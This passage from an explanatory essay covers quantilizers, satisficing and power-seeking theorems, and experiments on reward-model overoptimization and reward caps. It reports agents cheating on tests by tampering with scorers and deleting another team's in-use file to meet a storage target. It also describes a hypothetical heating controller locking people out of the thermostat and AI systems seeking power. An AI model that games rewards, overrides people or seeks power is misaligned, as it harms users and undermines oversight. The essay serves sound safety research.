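Suppose leaving the thermostat unlocked has a penalty of 1 and locking it has a penalty of 4. If β is 0, each plan has a 50% chance of being chosen. The chance of locking falls to about 5% if β is 1 and about 0.01% if β is 3. A very high β amounts to minimizing the penalty, which the paper advises against.

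The thermostat example shows why that caution is sensible. Disordering potential includes other people's unpredictability, so locking the occupants out of the thermostat could reduce it. A preference for predictable temperatures would also favor the lock. Comparing the plan with normal behavior should count against the lock, since few people lock their families out of the thermostat. So safety criteria are better than random choice only if they penalize the right things.

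### Quantilizers and their bound

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a design that relies on normal behavior throughout. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people might take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates people. As q approaches 0, it increasingly picks the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

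The design limits how much harm the score can overlook. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out a proof that works as follows:

1. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it.
2. Actions below the cutoff have Q(a) = 0. For those above it, the quantilizer divides D(a) by q so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action exactly at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains, which is never more than D(a)/q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
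3. Let h(a) be the harm that the score overlooks, and assume it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of the trusted distribution, so drawing from its best tenth multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and drawing from its best hundredth by at most 100.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the ways people manage their heating involves locking others out. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would lock others out at most once in 1,000 choices, even if doing so scored best, in which case a maximizer would do it every time. MIRI gives a similar answer to the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer. A quantilizer will rarely build one if the trusted distribution makes that action very unlikely.

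The same proof works for an acceptable range. Suppose people's ordinary behavior falls within the range with probability p, and a controller copies that behavior but discards every action that would miss the range. Each remaining action becomes 1/p times as likely, so expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/p. That factor is at most 2.5 if people normally keep the room within Ben's range on 40% of evenings, but it could be 100 if they do so on only 1%. Aiming for a range is therefore much safer when people already meet it often.

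These bounds depend on the assumption that hidden effects are never beneficial. Suppose one rare action does €1,000 of hidden damage and another, equally rare, brings €1,000 of hidden benefit. People's behavior then does no hidden harm on average, but a quantilizer might often choose the harmful action and never the beneficial one. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation still has a guarantee.

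The trusted distribution also has to cause little harm itself, because a multiple of a large harm is still large. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a small model, whose results can be calculated exactly, to demonstrate a related problem. With one faulty score, optimization improved the true result at first. With another, a high-scoring bad output was already easy to reach from the system's original behavior, and optimization made the true result worse from the start.

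Repeated choices also weaken the bound. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes a new choice every evening, a harmful plan that takes two evenings can become 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, and a plan that takes three evenings can become 1,000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps and finds that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

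Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games with scores that a system could exploit. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to move forward but scored points for leaning forward, so a reinforcement learning agent learned to lean over and fall. The quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring human attempts, and in all three games they did better on the true goal than the reinforcement learning agents.

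The robot game was the only one in which a quantilizer, using the top 1% of attempts, clearly beat a system that imitated all the human attempts. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than that system. Most of the protection therefore seems to have come from imitating people, with selection by score adding little.

### Satisficing and power

A satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable options is not constrained by a trusted distribution. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that such a system can tend to keep its options open, which they treat as a form of power-seeking.

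The simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, in some order, to the system that controls him. There are six possible orders, and the table shows how many of them make each result more likely.

| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
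|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among values of 3 or more | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose at random among values of 0 or more | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The paper states that survival has the advantage in two-thirds of the assignments for both satisficers and maximizers. However, its figures for satisficers with a threshold of 3 show an advantage in only one-third, with ties in the rest, so survival still never loses. Lowering the threshold to 0 strengthens the tendency to favor survival, because all three outcomes are then acceptable and two of them require Pac-Man to survive.

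The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a larger one that contains n copies of it. Among all the ways of rearranging the outcomes' values, at least n times as many favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. This holds for maximizers, satisficers and systems that minimize their score, because swapping the values of two outcomes can redirect the choice each system makes, a property Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability.

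Several assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real systems. The outcomes have to be symmetrical enough that swapping them leaves the full list of options unchanged. The theorem also gives every rearrangement of the values equal weight, although people don't choose goals at random. Ben wants a warm living room, and most rearrangements of his values would give him goals that nobody has.

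The theorem also assumes that the satisficer treats all acceptable options alike. It covers quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over plans, but not those that start from human behavior. It also doesn't cover safety criteria like those of Dima and colleagues if they distinguish between equally acceptable plans. Designs that the theorem doesn't cover could still seek power for other reasons.

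In *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, a later post about the paper, Turner writes that the results are informative about systems that choose actions for their outcomes. But he considers the usual worries about utility maximization subtly misguided, and he warns against assuming that a trained system pursues the reward that shaped it. A commenter adds that the theorem's sense of "most" can be circular. Most rearrangements can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, so the result doesn't always rank what systems will seek.

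Thorstad argues that even if power would help a system achieve many goals, the system won't necessarily pursue it at any cost. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that AI systems lack such restraints and would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The controller that locks the thermostat is a much smaller case, but it has no such restraints, because its only goal is to keep the room within Ben's range.

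## Experiments on capped and thresholded objectives

AI agents still cheat on ordinary tasks, some far more often than others. Gray Swan, the AI safety company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, began publishing its test results in December 2026. In one test of 20 models across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

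Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A constraint against deleting files in use would have protected the file, but an instruction to free between 9,000 and 10,000 megabytes would not, because deleting the file meets that target.

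These models differ in many ways besides their training objectives, so the ranking can't show whether a capped objective would have made any of them cheat less. Finding out requires experiments in which researchers change only the objective.

### How researchers measure overoptimization

To detect overoptimization, researchers need a trusted judgment of quality that plays no part in training. Asking people at every stage would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in their place:

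1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold model.
2. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher.
3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimized a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
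5. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

Both scores rose at first. With further optimization, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by how far the language model had drifted from its starting point. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new model gives. For best-of-n sampling it has a simple formula:

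KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10. If d is the square root of the KL, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers. By about 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gain has dropped to 0.75. When d is 4, the gain is zero, so the selected answers are no better than the starting model's.

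The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL.

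### Why the curve turns down

Random errors in the proxy aren't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The expected quality of an answer with a given proxy score is then

proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected quality of 1, and an answer with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. Proxy scores this high overstate quality, but answers with higher scores are still better on average, so a cap at 2 would sacrifice quality without any benefit.

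Something else has to go wrong for the curve to fall, and Gao and colleagues mostly blame answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The heating controller has the same problem, since its comfort score is accurate up to 24 °C and wrong above that. A cap is useful when the proxy fails at high scores, but only lowers quality when the proxy is noisy everywhere.

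The experiment leaves out errors in human judgment, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. People sometimes pick an answer that only looks right, and a system trained on their choices can exploit that weakness even if its reward model predicts the choices perfectly.

### Later measurements of the same curve

Methods such as DPO also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the trusted measure and found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

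In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

Their theory puts a limit on the improvement over the starting model. With M comparisons and a permitted KL of K, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

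√(the smaller of ln M and K)

By this formula, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by only about 40%. The measured peaks closely followed the predicted shape. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. However, ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well for that proxy. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies when the labels were free of noise.

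The practical advice is to increase K in step with ln M, because a smaller K wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one risks overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and did not train a language model with reinforcement learning, so the rule still needs testing in the setting where developers would apply it.

The result also matters for setting a cap, because the best point to stop optimizing a proxy depends on how much data went into it. A cap that suits one reward model may be too high or too low for another. Ben's range of 20 to 22 °C, however, doesn't change when the controller collects more data. The level at which a proxy stops being reliable is therefore a different quantity from the level at which a person is satisfied, even though a developer could enforce either with the same code.

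### Holding each reward at its useful limit

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) set caps of the first kind, based on where each proxy stops being trustworthy. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Two automatic rewards measured how closely its line matched the real reply, allowing for synonyms, and whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. The trusted measure was an average of several other automatic scores for the quality and variety of the wording.

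They first trained models to maximize one reward at a time, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each time, the trusted measure rose and then fell. They called the reward level at that peak the proxy point. The two rewards were correlated, so raising one also changed the other. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to the results of all these runs and found the pair of reward levels at which the trusted measure was highest. This pair differed from the two separate proxy points, and training with it gave better results.

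They then compared five objectives. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, is the basis of all five.

| Method | Objective | Result on the trusted measure |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximize a weighted sum of the rewards while limiting drift | Below the best two |
| PPO-SAT | Bring both rewards to their proxy points | Below the best two |
| All-PPO | Maximize a weighted sum without passing either proxy point | Below the best two |
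| μ-PPO | Drift as little as possible, with both rewards at or above their proxy points | Second, by a small margin |
| ξ-PPO | Drift as little as possible, with both rewards exactly at their proxy points | Best |

ξ-PPO keeps adjusting the weight on each reward, as the training methods with a multiplier λ do, but lets it run from −1 to 1. If a reward passes its proxy point, its weight can become negative, so that training pushes the reward back down. μ-PPO's weights run from 0 to 1. It can stop encouraging a reward but can't push it down, and in the experiment one of its rewards drifted past the proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues think this may explain its slightly lower result. If so, it is a small piece of evidence that a target with an upper limit works better than a minimum.

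When the researchers lowered both targets by 10%, the model improved faster at first but leveled off at a lower quality. When they raised both by 10%, the model increased the rewards beyond the point where they were useful, and quality fell. ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO when the researchers ran both for three times as many steps as they had tuned them for.

Finding the proxy points took ten training runs. For a fair comparison, the researchers also gave PPO and PPO-SAT ten runs each to find good weights. They later developed a search that used less compute by adjusting the proxy points during a single, longer run, occasionally checking the trusted measure. It worked well, though it sometimes settled on a good pair of proxy points that wasn't the best one. The range of workable proxy points was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

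All of these methods need some access to the trusted measure, and a developer with that access could instead stop training when the measure starts to fall. Early stopping is imprecise with several rewards, however, because one reward may reach its proxy point long before another. ξ-PPO can hold the first reward in place until the second reaches its own. This is the paper's best argument for targets over early stopping, and it would apply equally to an assistant that has to be helpful, accurate and brief.

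The results are less favorable to aiming only for an acceptable set. PPO-SAT comes closest to this approach, since its only goal is to reach the targets, and it did not match the two methods that also minimized drift. Poorly chosen weights could be responsible, because PPO-SAT still needed fixed weights to balance missing the target for one reward against missing it for the other. All-PPO, the simplest example of maximizing under a cap, also fell short, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The comparison used only one small model, one set of conversations and automatic scores that no person checked.

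*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single reward model based on a language model, as a baseline for its own method. The researchers located the proxy point several times and kept the most conservative value. A low target like this is safer, but given the earlier result, it may also reduce quality somewhat.

### Ceilings on the reward

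A developer can limit how much reward a single answer can earn, instead of steering the average reward to a target. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons and optimized the language model against it with PPO. They then used another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

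Without any limit, the reward kept rising while the share of wins fell. Capping scores at 5 reduced the problem. The researchers preferred a method that levels off gradually, called Preference as Reward (PAR). It replaces an answer's score with the Bradley–Terry probability, computed from the reward model's scores, that the answer is preferred to the starting model's answer to the same prompt. A lead of 5 gives a reward of 0.993, and extending the lead to 10 adds less than 0.01, so the language model gains almost nothing from reaching extreme scores.

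The table shows results after one pass through the training data. The win rate is measured against the starting model and adjusted for answer length, so 50% means no improvement. The last column shows the score on a benchmark of general questions.

| Method | Win rate | Average length | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| PPO with no limit | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
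| Clip: limit scores to one standard deviation either side of the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Minmax: rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

PAR was the best of the nine versions the researchers trained. Clip failed completely even though it limits every score, so a cap doesn't guarantee success. Clip probably failed because its cap rises with the mean score during training, so the model can always earn a little more reward by scoring higher. Minmax also adjusts its limits during training, but its range can only widen, which shrinks the reward for any further improvement. A cap that rises with performance offers as little protection as a user whose standards fall as they get used to bad service.

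The comparison in the table exaggerates how much a ceiling helps a careful developer. PPO without a limit wins 0.1% of the time at the end of the run, but a careful developer would release an earlier version if it was better. Fu and colleagues saved ten versions during each run, and they acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the quality of the best one. PAR mainly helps by keeping quality high for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops. The reward also levels off during this period, so developers can tell when to stop without running extra tests.

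The benefit also depended on the model. In a second set of experiments, on different comparison data, training without a limit eventually ruined Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while PAR kept both stable. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with or without PAR. DPO, which has no score to cap, also did well on these data. Two of the researchers judged 200 pairs of answers from one PAR run and preferred the trained model's answer 70% and 71.5% of the time. The AI judge preferred it 68.5% of the time, so its verdicts on that run were probably roughly accurate.

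### Is a cap just weaker optimization?

In all these experiments, the capped systems also optimized less, so a cap might help only because it limits optimization. Early stopping and a stronger penalty on drift can do this without a cap, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists them alongside caps as remedies for excessive optimization.

Some evidence supports this. When Fu and colleagues made the drift penalty ten times as strong, the reward fell and the win rate rose. Lowering the ceiling had a similar effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a drift penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, because the score depended only on how far the model had drifted. They caution that this may depend on their settings. The two best methods in Moskovitz and colleagues' study minimize drift directly, so the targets alone can't explain those methods' success.

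In theory, the model that reaches a target average score on a single reward model with the least drift is exactly the model that ordinary training with a drift penalty would ideally produce. That model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give two answers, with scores of 0 and 1. A developer who sets a target average of 0.73 gets the same model as one who sets β to 1, and a target of 0.88 corresponds to a β of 2. The target is therefore a convenient way to choose how hard to optimize. With several rewards, the targets also determine the rewards' relative weights, but they do not make any of the rewards harder to exploit.

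A ceiling on each answer's score is different. Suppose the starting model gives poor answers 49.9% of the time, good answers 50% of the time, and answers that exploit an error in the reward model 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores these 0, 5 and 10, respectively. The table shows the results of the same formula with and without a ceiling of 5.

| Training | Poor answers | Good answers | Exploits |
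|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| β = 1, no ceiling | 0.5% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| β = 0.5, no ceiling | 7.4% | 90.4% | 2.2% |
| β = 1, ceiling of 5 | 0.7% | 99.1% | 0.2% |

Halving β removes most of the exploits but leaves more poor answers. Getting exploits down to 0.2% this way would require lowering β to about 0.1, at which point 38% of answers would be poor. The ceiling avoids this tradeoff because good answers and exploits earn the same reward, so training doesn't change the ratio between them. Exploits can't exceed 0.2% of answers, however strong the optimization. Without the ceiling, their share approaches 100% as β grows. As with a quantilizer, the bound holds because exploits were rare to begin with.

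The advantage depends on setting the ceiling correctly. With a ceiling of 8, the exploit still earns more than a good answer, and its share at β = 1 is 3.8%. With a ceiling of 0, poor and good answers earn the same, so training achieves nothing. Setting the ceiling requires knowing the score at which answers become good enough, which acceptability labels could supply. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the ideal solution. A real training run can drift among answers above the ceiling, because they all earn the same reward, and may find exploits that the starting model almost never produced.

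Apart from any effect on exploitation, a bounded reward can help PPO by stabilizing its critic, a second network trained to predict future reward. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. Fu and colleagues found that PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic, and concluded that stabilizing the critic is an important part of PAR's benefit. Their proof that PAR limits the variance of the reward total adds little, because the limit is one million at the setting they used for PPO.

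To isolate the effect of a cap, researchers would have to compare capped and uncapped systems that had drifted equally far, and use the best version from each run instead of the last. They would also have to repeat the comparison with an algorithm that has no critic.

A test of acceptable ranges would also need limits that come from people. Moskovitz and colleagues took theirs from automatic scores, and PAR levels off relative to the starting model's answer, which may itself be unacceptable. In a fair test, the same people would spend equal time giving comparisons and ranges for the same kinds of outcome. The researchers would then train one system on the comparisons and another on the ranges, both from the same starting model. People would have to judge the results both ways, by choosing between the two systems' outputs and by saying which outputs they accept. Bansal and colleagues found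 with ratings and comparisons that the format of the final test can change which system looks better.
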